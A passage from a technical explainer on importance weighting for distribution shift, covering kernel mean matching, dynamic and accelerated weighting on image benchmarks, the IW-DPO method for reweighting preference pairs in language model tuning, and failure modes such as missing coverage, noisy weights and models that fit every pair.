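Low-loss pairs make up 86% of training and 66% of deployment, so they all get a weight of 0.77. This is the average of their full weights in the training data: (0.72 × 0.33 + 0.14 × 3) / 0.86 = 0.77. *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Cornish and colleagues, 2023) proves the general rule for a related problem, in which a company judges a new recommendation policy from records of an old one. When a single number summarizes each example, the weight for that number equals the average of the full weights among the training examples that have it. Averaging is an advantage in that problem because the goal is only to estimate an average outcome, and the averaged weights do so with no more variance than the full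 ones, and usually less.

The loss-matching weights give the right average loss, 0.64, but each update follows the gradient, which depends on how the weight is divided among the pairs. With these weights, short answers win 58% of the type B comparisons, compared with 30% in deployment. The next update would therefore move type B towards short answers when it should move further towards long ones. It would also raise type A's margin from 0.5, when the best value is 0.41.

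Recalculating the weights after that update can fix this, because the two margins then differ in size. The four kinds of pair have four different losses, and matching the losses exactly would recover the true weights. A real dataset has thousands of examples with nearly equal losses, so some of the averaging always remains. At the start of DPO training, every pair has the same loss, so matching losses cannot tell them apart.

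### Kernel mean matching

Once every example has a description z, either features or a loss, the method looks for weights that make the training batch resemble the deployment batch. It uses kernel mean matching, which Huang, Gretton and colleagues (2006) introduced in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*. Their method finds the weights directly, without first estimating the two distributions. It minimizes

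‖ (1/n) Σ w_i φ(z_i) − (1/m) Σ φ(v_j) ‖²

Here z_1 to z_n describe the training examples, v_1 to v_m describe the deployment examples, and φ maps each description to a point in a high-dimensional space. The formula compares the weighted centre of the training points with the centre of the deployment points. The method doesn't need to compute φ, because expanding the square leaves only similarities between pairs of examples. Fang and colleagues measure similarity by exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²), which is 1 for identical descriptions and approaches 0 as they move apart. A training example gains weight if it resembles many deployment examples, and loses weight if it resembles many other training examples.

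The weights must also satisfy two conditions:

- Each weight lies between 0 and an upper bound B.
- The average weight in the batch differs from 1 by no more than a small number ε.

The average has to be near 1 because the true weights average exactly 1 over the training distribution. The upper bound B prevents a few examples from dominating a batch, but introduces bias whenever a true weight is larger than B. Fang and colleagues set B to 10 or 50 in their experiments with wrong labels and to 100 in those with rare classes.

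Kumagai and colleagues instead limit the weights by putting a mixture in the denominator, p_deploy / (α p_deploy + (1 − α) p_train), so that no weight can exceed 1/α. With α = 0.5, the four weights in the example become 0.5, 1.33, 1.5 and 1.5. They vary much less, but short answers would win 77% of type A comparisons instead of 60%, so part of the shift goes uncorrected.

With loss values as the descriptions, the full procedure for each batch is short:

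1. Draw a batch of training examples and a batch from the deployment sample.
2. Run both through the current network and calculate their losses.
3. Use kernel mean matching to find a weight for each training example.
4. Multiply the training losses by these weights and take the average.
5. Update the network to reduce that average, treating the weights as constants.

In the main experiments, the network first trains for one pass through the data with all examples weighted equally, so that its losses are somewhat informative before the method uses them.

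### What the 2020 experiments tested

Fang and colleagues used three image datasets. Fashion-MNIST has greyscale images of ten kinds of clothing, while CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. In one set of experiments, they corrupted the training labels and kept 1,000 correctly labelled images as the deployment sample. The table gives test accuracy in percent when 40% of the training labels were wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other classes.

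| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment sample only | 73.6 | 45.6 | 10.8 |
| Equal weights | 77.1 | 69.6 | 46.3 |
| Kernel mean matching on raw images | 80.5 | 44.3 | 10.6 |
| Learning to reweight | 85.9 | 76.7 | 42.2 |
| Static weights from losses | 88.7 | 76.4 | 47.4 |
| Dynamic weights from losses | 88.3 | 80.4 | 53.7 |

Kernel mean matching on raw images did far worse than no weighting on the colour photographs, which supports using a feature extractor. Dynamic weights beat static weights by 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on CIFAR-100, but gave no gain on the simpler clothing images. An earlier method, "Learning to reweight", adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the deployment sample directly. Its weights are not estimates of a true ratio, and Fang and colleagues warn that the method can overfit a small sample.

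Loss matching is unusually well suited to wrong labels. With 40% of labels wrong, the true weight of a correctly labelled image is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and that of a mislabelled image is close to 0. A partly trained network tends to have a low loss on correct labels and a high loss on wrong ones, so the loss alone nearly determines the weight. In the four-cell example, the loss alone is not enough to determine the weight, because an example with a high loss can express a minority opinion that becomes more common in deployment.

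In their other experiments, on Fashion-MNIST, Fang and colleagues changed how common the classes were. Eight classes had 100 or 200 times as many training images as the other two, while the test set had equal numbers of every class. The deployment sample contained ten images per class.

| Method | 100 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 83.5 | 79.1 |
| Dynamic weights | 84.0 | 81.4 |
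| True weights | 83.3 | 80.2 |

These differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs, which was about 1 to 2 points. They are still informative because the researchers knew the true weights here. At 100 to 1, an image from a rare class should have a weight of 80 and one from a common class a weight of 0.8. The dynamic weights differed from the true ones by 0.45 on average, compared with 1.10 for kernel mean matching on raw images. However, training with the true weights was no better than training with equal weights at 100 to 1, and was slightly worse than training with the estimated ones in both settings. At 200 to 1, the true weight of a rare image is 160, well above the upper bound of 100, but the dynamic method still had the highest accuracy. Closeness to the true weights therefore cannot fully explain the method's results.

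The method was given no information about which shift had occurred, so the results support the claim that it does not need this information. They are much weaker evidence that it can handle several shifts at once. The identity covers that case, but no experiment combined wrong labels with a change in class frequencies.

### The accelerated version of 2026

Solving the matching problem for every batch is slow. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for the original method on ImageNet-1K, a set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. One pass through the data took 20,499 seconds (5.7 hours), compared with 747 seconds for ordinary training. At that rate, the 300 passes in the paper's experiment would have taken 71 days.

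An exact solution is also wasteful, because the network and its losses change immediately afterwards. The accelerated version stores a weight for every training example, starting at 1. When an example appears in a batch, the method moves its stored weight one step in the direction that improves the match, then shifts the batch's weights to the nearest values that satisfy the constraints. It saves the new weights for the next time those examples appear. The accelerated version runs entirely on the GPU, whereas the original solver ran on the CPU and had to move data between the two.

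This reduced a pass through ImageNet to 985 seconds, about a third longer than ordinary training. Part of the measured speedup came from fixing the original code, which rebuilt its loader for the deployment sample at every step. Over ten training steps, that fix alone cut CPU time from 75.9 to 22.9 seconds, and the new weight updates cut it further to 3.4 seconds.

The accelerated version also lets the developer choose how to measure the mismatch between the weighted training data and the deployment sample. Besides kernel mean matching, it offers three measures:

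- Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here amounts to giving the deployment examples high weights on average, on a logarithmic scale, while the training weights still average 1.
- Squared distance between the estimated weights and the true ratio. The true ratio is unknown, but the part of the formula that depends on the estimates can be calculated from samples.
- Wasserstein-1 distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, which requires a second small network to estimate.

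The table shows accuracy in percent with 40% of the training labels wrong, as before. The deployment sample had 20,000 images for ImageNet and 1,000 for the others. The networks differ from those used in 2020, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 62.9 | 38.7 | 57.7 |
| Random weights | 82.7 | 53.6 | not reported |
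| Original dynamic weighting | 85.4 | 61.4 | too slow to finish |
| Accelerated, kernel mean matching | 86.7 | 62.3 | 64.7 |
| Accelerated, Kullback–Leibler | 87.1 | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| Accelerated, squared distance | 84.4 | 59.2 | 64.2 |
| Accelerated, Wasserstein-1 | 86.3 | 62.4 | 63.3 |

The random weights do surprisingly well. On CIFAR-10 they account for about 20 of the 24 points between equal weights and the best method, and when 30% of labels were wrong in a more regular pattern, they matched the original dynamic method at 88%. Random weights carry no information about deployment, so they probably help by making it harder for the network to memorize wrong labels. On CIFAR-100 the estimated weights have a clearer lead, of up to 10 points. There is no random baseline for ImageNet, so it is hard to say how much of the 8-point gain there comes from estimating the weights well.

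The accelerated version also needed very little deployment data. With only ten labelled images on CIFAR-10, the Kullback–Leibler variant reached 86.1%, compared with 61.0% for the original method. Ten images provide little information about the contents of a distribution with ten classes, but they can show that deployment examples usually have low losses, and a method needs little else to discard wrong labels. A shift that changed topics and preferences together would probably require a larger sample.

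Fang and colleagues also prove that the accelerated procedure converges. After S passes through the data, the expected squared size of the gradient is at most a constant divided by √S. The proof assumes that the loss and the weights are bounded, that the gradient changes smoothly, and that the weights change slowly relative to the network. It shows that training converges on the weighted objective, but not that the weights approach the true ratio or that the deployment loss is low.

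The new experiments again tested wrong labels and class frequencies separately. Kumagai and colleagues come closer to a natural joint shift, though their work is mainly about learning from sets of examples when only the proportion of positives in each set is known. In one test, they trained a model to predict diabetes from survey data on white non-Hispanic respondents and applied it to other racial groups. This change could affect both the respondents' characteristics and how these relate to the disease. With a few accurately labelled deployment examples, their method was 72.5% accurate, and so was the same model without importance weights. Training only on white non-Hispanic respondents gave 72.3%, so there was little room for any correction to improve accuracy on this shift.

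## IW-DPO: reweighting preference pairs with a small deployment sample

In *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models under Deployment Distribution Shift*, Lodkaew, Fang, Ishida and Sugiyama apply dynamic importance weighting to preference data. Their method, IW-DPO (importance-weighted direct preference optimization), multiplies the DPO loss on each training pair by that pair's estimated importance weight. The earlier image experiments changed one part of the data at a time, but at least one of the three experiments in this paper appears to change two parts together.

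### The data and the weighted loss

The developer starts with a training set of N preference pairs and a much smaller deployment sample. The aim is a policy with a low expected DPO loss in deployment, and IW-DPO pursues it by minimizing

weighted loss = (1/N) × [ w_1 × loss on pair 1 + … + w_N × loss on pair N ]

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary DPO. The sum covers only the training set, so deployment pairs affect the policy only through the weights, and the policy has little opportunity to memorize them. The drawback is that the policy never trains directly on the most relevant pairs the developer has.

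Lodkaew and colleagues assume that any pair that can occur in deployment can also occur in training, which all such weighting requires. Their stated key assumption is that some training pairs are already useful for the deployment task and others are not. Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car. One answer explains how to force the door, which is helpful but could assist a thief, and another suggests calling a locksmith. A developer who wants a harmless assistant would give more weight to pairs with answers like the second.

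The key assumption is stronger than the formal condition about which pairs can occur. If a kind of pair has a one-in-a-million probability in training, the formal condition holds, but a training set of 100,000 pairs will probably contain no example of it.

The weight joins a factor that DPO already applies to each update. The step for one pair is proportional to

w × σ(−b · m) × b × [ gradient of log π(y1 | x) − gradient of log π(y2 | x) ]

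If the policy ranks one pair correctly by a margin of 0.5 and another wrongly by the same margin, DPO's factor, σ(−b · m), is 0.38 for the first pair and 0.62 for the second, so ordinary DPO gives the misranked pair more influence. Weights of 3 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second change the factors to 1.13 and 0.12, which gives the correctly ranked pair about nine times as much influence as the misranked one.

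No unbiased estimator of importance weights is known, according to *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023), so a weighted average of this kind is not an unbiased estimate of the deployment loss. It can still approach the correct value as the data grow if the estimated weights approach the true ones. But IW-DPO compares short summaries instead of whole pairs, so pairs with the same summary again share an average weight. The quality of the weights therefore depends heavily on what the summary contains.

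### From log-probabilities to weights

The training loop follows the same steps as for images, except that it needs the log-probability of every response under both the policy and the reference policy. The reference policy is frozen, so the developer can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. A transformation reduces each pair to one or two numbers. A density ratio estimator then compares these numbers between the training and deployment batches to give each training pair a weight.

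Kernel mean matching is one such estimator. In their 2026 paper on images, Fang and colleagues describe another, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which models the weight as a sum of bumps:

w(z) = a_1 exp( −(z − v_1)² / 2h² ) + … + a_k exp( −(z − v_k)² / 2h² )

Here z is the number that summarizes a training pair, v_1 to v_k summarize deployment pairs, and h sets the width of the bumps. The estimator maximizes the average of log w over the deployment sample by adjusting the non-negative coefficients a_1 to a_k. Because the training weights must average 1, it puts more weight where deployment pairs are more concentrated than training pairs.

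Lodkaew and colleagues report that the choice of estimator made no significant difference. This is plausible because distributions of one or two numbers are much easier to compare than distributions of whole conversations. If the losses take only two values, for instance, any sound estimator with enough data will give the same two ratios.

The amount of computation is a greater concern. Fang and colleagues write that dynamic weighting is inefficient when extended to language model alignment, as the original was. Their faster procedure needs only the losses on the two batches, so it should in principle work for IW-DPO-L too, but they tested it only on images.

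### Summarizing a pair by its loss or its rewards

IW-DPO has two variants. IW-DPO-L summarizes a pair by its DPO loss, and IW-DPO-R by the implicit rewards of its two responses, where

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

This leaves out the term β log Z(x), which cancels in the DPO loss but not when the summary lists the two rewards separately. The values in IW-DPO-R therefore can't be used to compare quality across prompts. This may not matter for weighting, which only requires that pairs common in deployment tend to have different values from pairs that are rare there.

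For the two replies to the panicking presenter, with β = 0.1, log-ratios of +2 and −3 give rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, while log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give −0.1 and −0.6. The rewards differ by 0.5 in both cases, so the losses are equal. IW-DPO-L therefore has to give the two pairs the same weight, but IW-DPO-R can give them different weights because it uses the rewards themselves.

These values also fit the earlier example of short and long answers. Suppose the policy's rewards for the short and long answers are 0.2 and −0.3 on type A prompts, and −0.6 and −0.1 on type B prompts. Both the prompt mix and the preference on type A prompts have changed. The table shows the weights that would result from matching each summary exactly.

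| Pair | True weight | From the loss | From the rewards, preferred response first | From the rewards, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, short preferred | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Type A, long preferred | 2 | 2.43 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Type B, short preferred | 3 | 2.43 | 3 | 3 |
| Type B, long preferred | 3 | 0.77 | 3 | 3 |

The rewards recover every true weight if the preferred response always comes first, but only the prompt shift if the two responses come in random order. With random order, a type A pair has the summary (0.2, −0.3) half the time and (−0.3, 0.2) the other half, whichever response the user preferred.

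The poster for IW-DPO writes the reward summary as a function of x, y1, y2 and b, but the formula that follows contains only the two rewards. Read literally, it omits the label. For any given prompt and responses, the label part of the importance weight then averages out:

p_train(+1) × [ p_deploy(+1) / p_train(+1) ] + p_train(−1) × [ p_deploy(−1) / p_train(−1) ] = 1

If only the preference labels have changed, every weight is therefore 1 and IW-DPO-R is the same as ordinary DPO. In a joint shift, both possible labels on a pair get the same weight, so the best DPO margin for that pair does not change, even if users have reversed their preference.

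When the two responses are in random order, the rewards don't show which one was preferred, and the loss depends on the label but doesn't show the level of the rewards. Putting the preferred response first, as many DPO datasets do, solves this problem. The summary then contains the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, whose difference determines the loss, so IW-DPO-R would use all the information in IW-DPO-L as well as the level of the rewards.

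IW-DPO-L does respond to a pure preference-label shift, but it can also distort preferences that have not changed. Suppose the prompt mix stays the same and type A's preference for short answers falls from 90% to 45%. With the same partly trained policy, matching the losses gives a weight of 0.58 to pairs on which users agree with the policy and 3.57 to pairs on which they disagree. Short answers then win 59% of the weighted type A comparisons, much closer to 45% than the original 90% was. But they also win 72% of the weighted type B comparisons, where the correct figure is still 30%.

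At the start of training, every implicit reward is 0, so the rewards are as uninformative as the losses, and both variants must start out close to ordinary DPO. Later, the summaries reflect how far tuning has moved the policy on each response, which may depend little on the subject of the text. A question about black holes and a question about a fictional spaceship will have similar summaries if tuning has changed the answers to both by similar amounts.

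Implicit rewards may also work less well on unfamiliar data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that DPO's implicit reward performed worse under distribution shift than a separately trained reward model. IW-DPO can tolerate some errors, because a summary that ranks two responses wrongly can still separate two groups of pairs. But if the rewards on deployment pairs are mostly noise, relevant and irrelevant pairs will overlap and the weights will tend towards 1. In the 2024 paper, a small Gemma model improved after two rounds of tuning with either kind of reward, so the weaker implicit reward was still useful.

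Lodkaew and colleagues found clearer differences between weights with IW-DPO-R, which the extra number in its summary would help explain. These clearer differences are encouraging, but do not alone show that the resulting model gives better answers.

### The three simulated deployments

Each experiment trains a model on a mix of relevant and irrelevant pairs, then tests it on relevant ones. SafeRLHF is a preference dataset about safety, and SHP is one whose domains include science and science fiction. CALI is a dataset for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. These judgements can depend on a reader's culture, for example on what the reader assumes happens at a wedding.

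| Intended model | Dataset | Mixed in the training set | Deployment | Parts that appear to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | SafeRLHF | Helpful but harmful responses, and helpful and harmless responses | Helpful and harmless responses | Prompts and responses, possibly preference labels |
| Science | SHP | Science fiction prompts and science prompts | Science | Prompts, possibly preference labels |
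| Culture-aware | CALI | American and Indian preference labels | Indian preference labels | Preference labels |

The harmlessness experiment is the clearest case of several parts changing at once, and the science experiment may be another. The cultural experiment changes only the preference labels, so it tests whether the method works without knowledge of the shift type, but not whether it can handle a combination of shifts.

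The researchers give two possible shift types for both the harmlessness and the science experiments, apparently because they leave open whether the preference labels changed as well. Their uncertainty about shifts they built themselves illustrates why a developer might want a method that does not need to know the type of shift. In the science experiments, the data may not show whether the labels changed. Readers of science fiction may value invention where readers of science value accuracy, but if the two domains share no prompts, nobody has judged the same pair by both standards.

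Mixing relevant pairs into the training set also makes the weights simpler. Suppose a share α of the training pairs comes from the deployment distribution and the rest comes from elsewhere. Then

p_train(s) = α × p_deploy(s) + (1 − α) × p_other(s)

and dividing p_deploy(s) by p_train(s) gives

w(s) = (probability that s came from the relevant part) / α

If α is 0.2, no weight can exceed 5. If the two parts do not overlap, every relevant pair has a weight of 5 and every other pair has a weight of 0. Perfect weighting would then amount to deleting the irrelevant pairs, much as in the image experiments with wrong labels.

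In the science experiment, a developer who knew which domain each prompt came from could do this without estimating any weights. IW-DPO would be more useful when the training set has no domain labels or when the relevant pairs are spread across its sources. The experiment's training set was also built to cover the deployment distribution, which a developer usually cannot ensure in practice. If a new assistant writes longer answers than any in the old dataset, that dataset has no pairs with answers of similar length to upweight.

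In the cultural experiment, by contrast, the same pair can be relevant to both groups. Suppose American and Indian annotators each supply half the training labels, and the deployment population is Indian. If 80% of the Indian annotators but only 20% of the Americans choose the first answer on an item, that answer wins 50% of the training comparisons and 80% of the deployment comparisons. A label for it should have a weight of 1.6, and a label against it 0.4. An American's label for the first answer gets the same weight as an Indian annotator's because the two records are identical. On an item where both groups choose the first answer 80% of the time, every weight is 1.

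### How large the gains were

Lodkaew and colleagues report an improvement of about 4% in overall win rate over standard DPO. The improvement was larger in the harmlessness and science experiments and smaller in the cultural experiment. Performance fell as the shift became more severe.

A 4% improvement can mean four percentage points or 4% of the original rate. From a win rate of 50%, the first meaning gives 54% and the second gives 52%. Either improvement would be modest. Measuring a difference this small takes many comparisons, since estimating a single win rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 2,400.

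The comparison with standard DPO also doesn't separate the effect of weighting the training pairs from the effect of using a deployment sample, since IW-DPO does both and standard DPO does neither. Running standard DPO on the training set and the deployment sample together would help separate them. Running it on only the relevant training pairs would show how much good weights could achieve, at least where the relevant and irrelevant parts do not overlap. Random weights, which did surprisingly well on images, would be another useful control.

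The smaller gain in the cultural experiment is consistent with how the summaries work. IW-DPO-R cannot correct a change in preference labels alone if its code follows the formula on the poster and the responses are in random order. If it gave clearly different weights to labels typical of American and Indian annotators, the order of the responses must have indicated the label.

That explanation does not cover IW-DPO-L, because its loss does depend on the label. IW-DPO-L may have difficulty because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, suppose that on each of two equally common items, 80% of Indian annotators and 20% of American annotators choose the first answer, and each country supplies half of the training labels. The policy favours the first answer on one item and the second answer on the other, by the same margin. Annotators agree with the policy in half of the training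 comparisons. In deployment they agree 80% of the time on one item and 20% on the other, which also averages to half. Matching the losses therefore gives every pair a weight of 1, although the true weights are 1.6 and 0.4.

A simpler possibility is that American and Indian annotators agreed about most items. Most true weights would then be close to 1, and even perfect weighting would change little. Weighting is easier in the harmlessness experiment because harmful and harmless answers differ in their text. Tuning is likely to affect many harmful answers in a similar way, which gives both summaries a consistent signal.

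A smaller share of relevant pairs would explain the weaker results under severe shift, if more severe shift does reduce that share. At a 5% share, a training set of 10,000 pairs contains only 500 relevant ones, each with a weight of up to 20. Even with perfect weights, the model would have only those 500 relevant pairs to learn from.

### What the developer needs instead of the shift type

Lodkaew and colleagues write in their abstract that IW-DPO applies to joint shifts "without explicitly assuming the type of distribution shift". The weighting identity supports this, but the choice of summary can reintroduce an assumption. For example, a developer who uses rewards in random order in effect assumes that preferences stayed the same.

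IW-DPO uses the deployment sample in place of knowledge about the type of shift. Son et al. instead use the dates of the preference pairs, while Ackermann et al. and Nguyen et al. use the probabilities that two models assign to the responses. IW-DPO assumes less about what changed, but it requires people to judge pairs from the new setting.

The prompts, responses and preference labels in the deployment sample all have to come from deployment. Suppose a company is preparing a grief-support assistant and collects real questions from bereaved users, but pays its usual annotators to choose between the replies. The sample will reflect the users' prompts but the annotators' preferences. IW-DPO may then correct the prompt mix without correcting the preferences, and the mistake won't be visible in the weights.

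After release, the tuned model writes the responses itself, so their distribution in deployment depends partly on how training turns out. IW-DPO treats the responses in its sample as a fixed target. This is reasonable when the developer wants responses of a known kind, such as harmless ones, but less so when the aim is to keep up with a changing policy, as it is for Ackermann and colleagues.

The sample must also be large enough to estimate the weights. In the short-and-long example with both parts changed, 34% of deployment pairs have a high loss, compared with 14% of training pairs, so the loss-based weight is 2.43. With 100 deployment pairs, the estimated deployment share has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so the estimated weight could range from 1.8 to 3.1. A more detailed summary has fewer deployment pairs for each value, so its weights are less precise. For example, type A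 pairs with the long answer preferred make up 16% of deployment and 8% of training. Their true weight is 2, but the estimate could range from 1.1 to 2.9.

When users change again, the developer can keep the large training set but has to collect a new deployment sample, estimate new weights and tune the policy again. The developer cannot tell from the old weights which part of the data has changed. If those weights are all close to 1, there may have been no shift, or the summary may not have captured it. To find out, the developer would have to examine the prompts, responses and labels in the deployment sample directly.

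## Where reweighting fails: missing coverage, few useful examples and flexible models

Reweighting can fail to prepare a model for deployment even when the importance weights are accurate. The training set may lack some kinds of pairs that users will produce, or contain so few of them that weighting them heavily mostly amplifies noise. A large network can also fit every training pair so closely that the weights no longer affect what it learns.

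### Pairs that training never contains

Statisticians call the set of examples that can occur under a distribution its support. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) compares the supports of training and deployment, which gives four cases:

| Case | An example | Weighted training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same support | Homework and holiday questions occur in both, in different proportions | Equals the deployment loss |
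| Training is wider | Training also has poetry requests, which users never make | Equals the deployment loss |
| Deployment is wider | Users also ask about tax, which training lacks | Too low |
| Partial overlap | Training has poetry but no tax, and deployment has tax but no poetry | Too low |

The proof starts by splitting the deployment loss into two sums, one over the pairs that can occur in training and one over the pairs that cannot:

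deployment loss = Σ over covered pairs of p_deploy(s) × loss(s) + Σ over missing pairs of p_deploy(s) × loss(s)

Weighting the training pairs by p_deploy / p_train reproduces the first sum but omits the second, because the training set contains none of its pairs. The DPO loss, −log σ(b · m), is positive for any finite margin, so the second sum is positive and the weighted loss is lower than the deployment loss for every policy.

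An objective that is too low is harmless if its minimum is still in the right place, as when it is always half the correct value. Whether the minimum moves here depends on the missing pairs. The 2023 paper illustrates this with red and blue points in four squares. Training covers only the two squares on the left, red above and blue below, while deployment covers all four. A model trained with weights does well if the squares on the right have the same colours as their neighbours, but does no better than guessing if the colours on the right are reversed. The training points and their true weights are the same in both cases.

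In the short-and-long example with both parts changed, suppose the training set had no type B pairs in which users preferred the long answer. Those pairs make up 42% of deployment. The true weights of the remaining pairs would average 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.18 = 0.58 over the training set, and a developer who saw that average could infer that reweighting could not cover the other 42% of deployment.

Kernel mean matching and the Kullback–Leibler method would hide this warning, because they keep the average weight at or near 1. Either would multiply all the weights by the same factor, about 1.7, which does not change which policy is best. The squared-distance method of Fang and colleagues has no such constraint, so it could return an average of 0.58.

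Even then, the summary has to distinguish the missing pairs from the rest, and the loss may not. Suppose the policy favours the short answer by a margin of 0.5 for both types, and the three remaining kinds of pair keep their relative frequencies. The missing type B pairs then have the same loss as type A pairs in which users preferred the long answer. Matching the losses gives those type A pairs a weight of 6.2 instead of their true weight of 1.7, because they also have to compensate for the missing pairs. Long answers end up winning 60% of the weighted type A comparisons when they should win 40%, and short answers still win every type B comparison when they should win 30%. The gap in the type B data therefore makes the correction for type A wrong too, and the weights average exactly 1 without any constraint.

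### Training directly on what is missing

The remedy in the 2023 paper is generalized importance weighting (GIW), which trains on deployment examples wherever the training set has nothing similar:

1. Train a network briefly on the training set and use one of its inner layers to turn each input into a list of features.
2. Fit a one-class support vector machine to the training features. This kind of classifier learns the region that one set of points occupies, without needing any examples from outside it.
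3. Score each example in the deployment sample, and divide the sample into a covered part and an uncovered part.
4. Let α be the share of the sample in the covered part.
5. Use dynamic importance weighting to match the training set to the covered part only.
6. Minimize α × (weighted average loss on the training set) + (1 − α) × (average loss on the uncovered deployment examples).

If the split and the weights are correct, this objective equals the deployment loss in all four cases. When the training set covers everything that appears in deployment, α is 1 and GIW reduces to ordinary importance weighting.

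The drawback is that training relies heavily on a few examples. With 10,000 training pairs and 100 deployment pairs, perfectly splitting the data in the short-and-long example would leave about 42 uncovered pairs, each with about 170 times the weight of an average training pair. The paper acknowledges that a model may overfit these pairs, which may make its performance on the uncovered part look better than it is.

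However, GIW would not find a perfect split in this example, because its classifier uses only inputs. The training set contains type B prompts and both of their answers, and lacks only one of the two labels. The researchers consider such gaps very rare. They may be less rare in preference data, since annotators may have to follow a labelling guide that requires them to reject every answer of a certain kind. Listing the preferred response first would help, as it does for IW-DPO-R, because the missing label would then show up as an unfamiliar input.

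The experiments used images. In one, a network had to tell odd digits from even ones after training only on 0 to 3. In another, it had to recognise digits in red, green and blue after training only on red ones. A third used photographs from 20 broad categories, each with five subcategories, only two of which appeared in training. The deployment sample had 20 images for each digit task and 1,000 for the photographs. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

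| Method | Odd or even | Coloured digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment sample only | 78.9 | 31.2 | 28.6 |
| Training set first, then deployment sample | 88.3 | 80.4 | 42.8 |
| Dynamic importance weighting | 80.5 | 39.5 | 55.8 |
| GIW | 95.2 | 93.9 | 59.7 |

For odd and even digits, dynamic weighting barely beat training on 20 deployment images alone. Training on the main set and then on those images easily beat dynamic weighting on both digit tasks. Much of GIW's advantage on these tasks may therefore come from learning directly from deployment examples, which IW-DPO never does. On the photographs, continued training did worse than weighting, while a domain adaptation method that aligns each class's features across the two settings reached 60.9%, narrowly beating GIW. With 40% of the training labels wrong, that method fell to 40.7% and GIW to 45.5%.

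The split was easy in these tests because covered and uncovered images had clearly separate scores. Conversations about neighbouring subjects may be harder to separate, so the researchers tested the effect of errors in the split, using the odd-or-even task with 20% of labels wrong. Moving half of the uncovered images into the covered part cut accuracy from 94.6% to 89.0%, while the opposite error only reduced it to 94.0%. A developer who is unsure about an example would therefore do better to treat it as uncovered.

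### Pairs that are too few

When the training set does cover deployment, the weights still make its average noisier. Suppose each loss varies randomly with variance V. The average of n unweighted losses has variance V / n. If the weights average 1 and are unrelated to the noise, the weighted average has variance V × (mean squared weight) / n. It is as precise as an unweighted average of a smaller number of pairs:

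effective sample size = n / (mean squared weight)

When both parts change in the short-and-long example, the mean squared weight is

0.72 × 0.33² + 0.08 × 2² + 0.06 × 3² + 0.14 × 3² = 2.2

so 10,000 training pairs are worth about 4,500. If only the preference had changed they would be worth about 3,600, and if only the mix had changed, about 3,100. The three shifts produce the same overall result, but correcting them costs different amounts of data.

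If a share α of the n training pairs is relevant and the rest have zero weight, the effective sample size is the number of relevant pairs, α × n. This is consistent with the weaker results of IW-DPO under severe shift.

Weights based on the probabilities of whole responses can be far worse, because they multiply one ratio per token. Suppose the token ratios are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a mean square of only 1.05. For a 200-token reply, the mean squared weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, so 10,000 pairs give an effective sample size of less than one. This is why Ackermann and colleagues flatten their weights and Nguyen and colleagues cap theirs.

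Capping, or clipping, replaces every weight above a limit with the limit, which reduces noise but adds bias. The table shows the size of both effects in the short-and-long example. Capping also lowers the average weight below 1, so the effective sample size here is n × (average weight)² / (mean squared weight).

| Cap on the weights | Effective size of 10,000 pairs | Type A share of prompts | Short answer preferred, type A |
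|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 4,500 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 5,300 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 7,500 | 62% | 75% |
| All weights equal | 10,000 | 80% | 90% |

A cap of 2 happens to keep the preferences right and distorts only the mix of prompts. A cap of 1 moves both the preferences and the mix back towards the training data. Equal weights give the largest effective sample size but correct nothing, so a high value is no evidence that the weights are good. The loss-matching weights of 0.77 and 2.43, discussed earlier under dynamic weighting, also give an effective sample size of about 7,500, although they produced the wrong preference for type B.

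Effective sample size measures only the noise from the training set. The weights are also uncertain, because they are estimated from the deployment sample. If the four kinds of pair are matched exactly, the weighted training set has the same proportions as that sample, including its random errors. A sample of 100 deployment pairs, 40 of them from type A, estimates type A's preference only to within about 15 percentage points, so the best margin for type A could be between −0.20 and 1.10. A million more training pairs would not narrow this range. The training set does add variety, because it gives the policy thousands of different type A conversations to learn from instead of 40.

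### Models that fit every pair

Weights matter most when a model has to make some errors, because they determine which errors add more to the training loss. If the model can fit every training pair, all the losses can approach zero together, and so can their weighted sum, whatever the weights are.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the predictions. Flipping 5% of the training labels changed this result little, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

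L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored part of the effect of reweighting, but dropout did not. Removing examples from one class had a lasting effect, unlike reducing their weight.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained theoretically why the effect of the weights fades. When a linear classifier can separate the two classes, training with the logistic loss gradually turns the boundary towards the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, gave a simple reason why weights do not change which boundary training approaches. Giving a point a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and the copies are no closer to the boundary than the original.

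The shape of the loss shows how the fading happens. For a large positive margin m, the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), so

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

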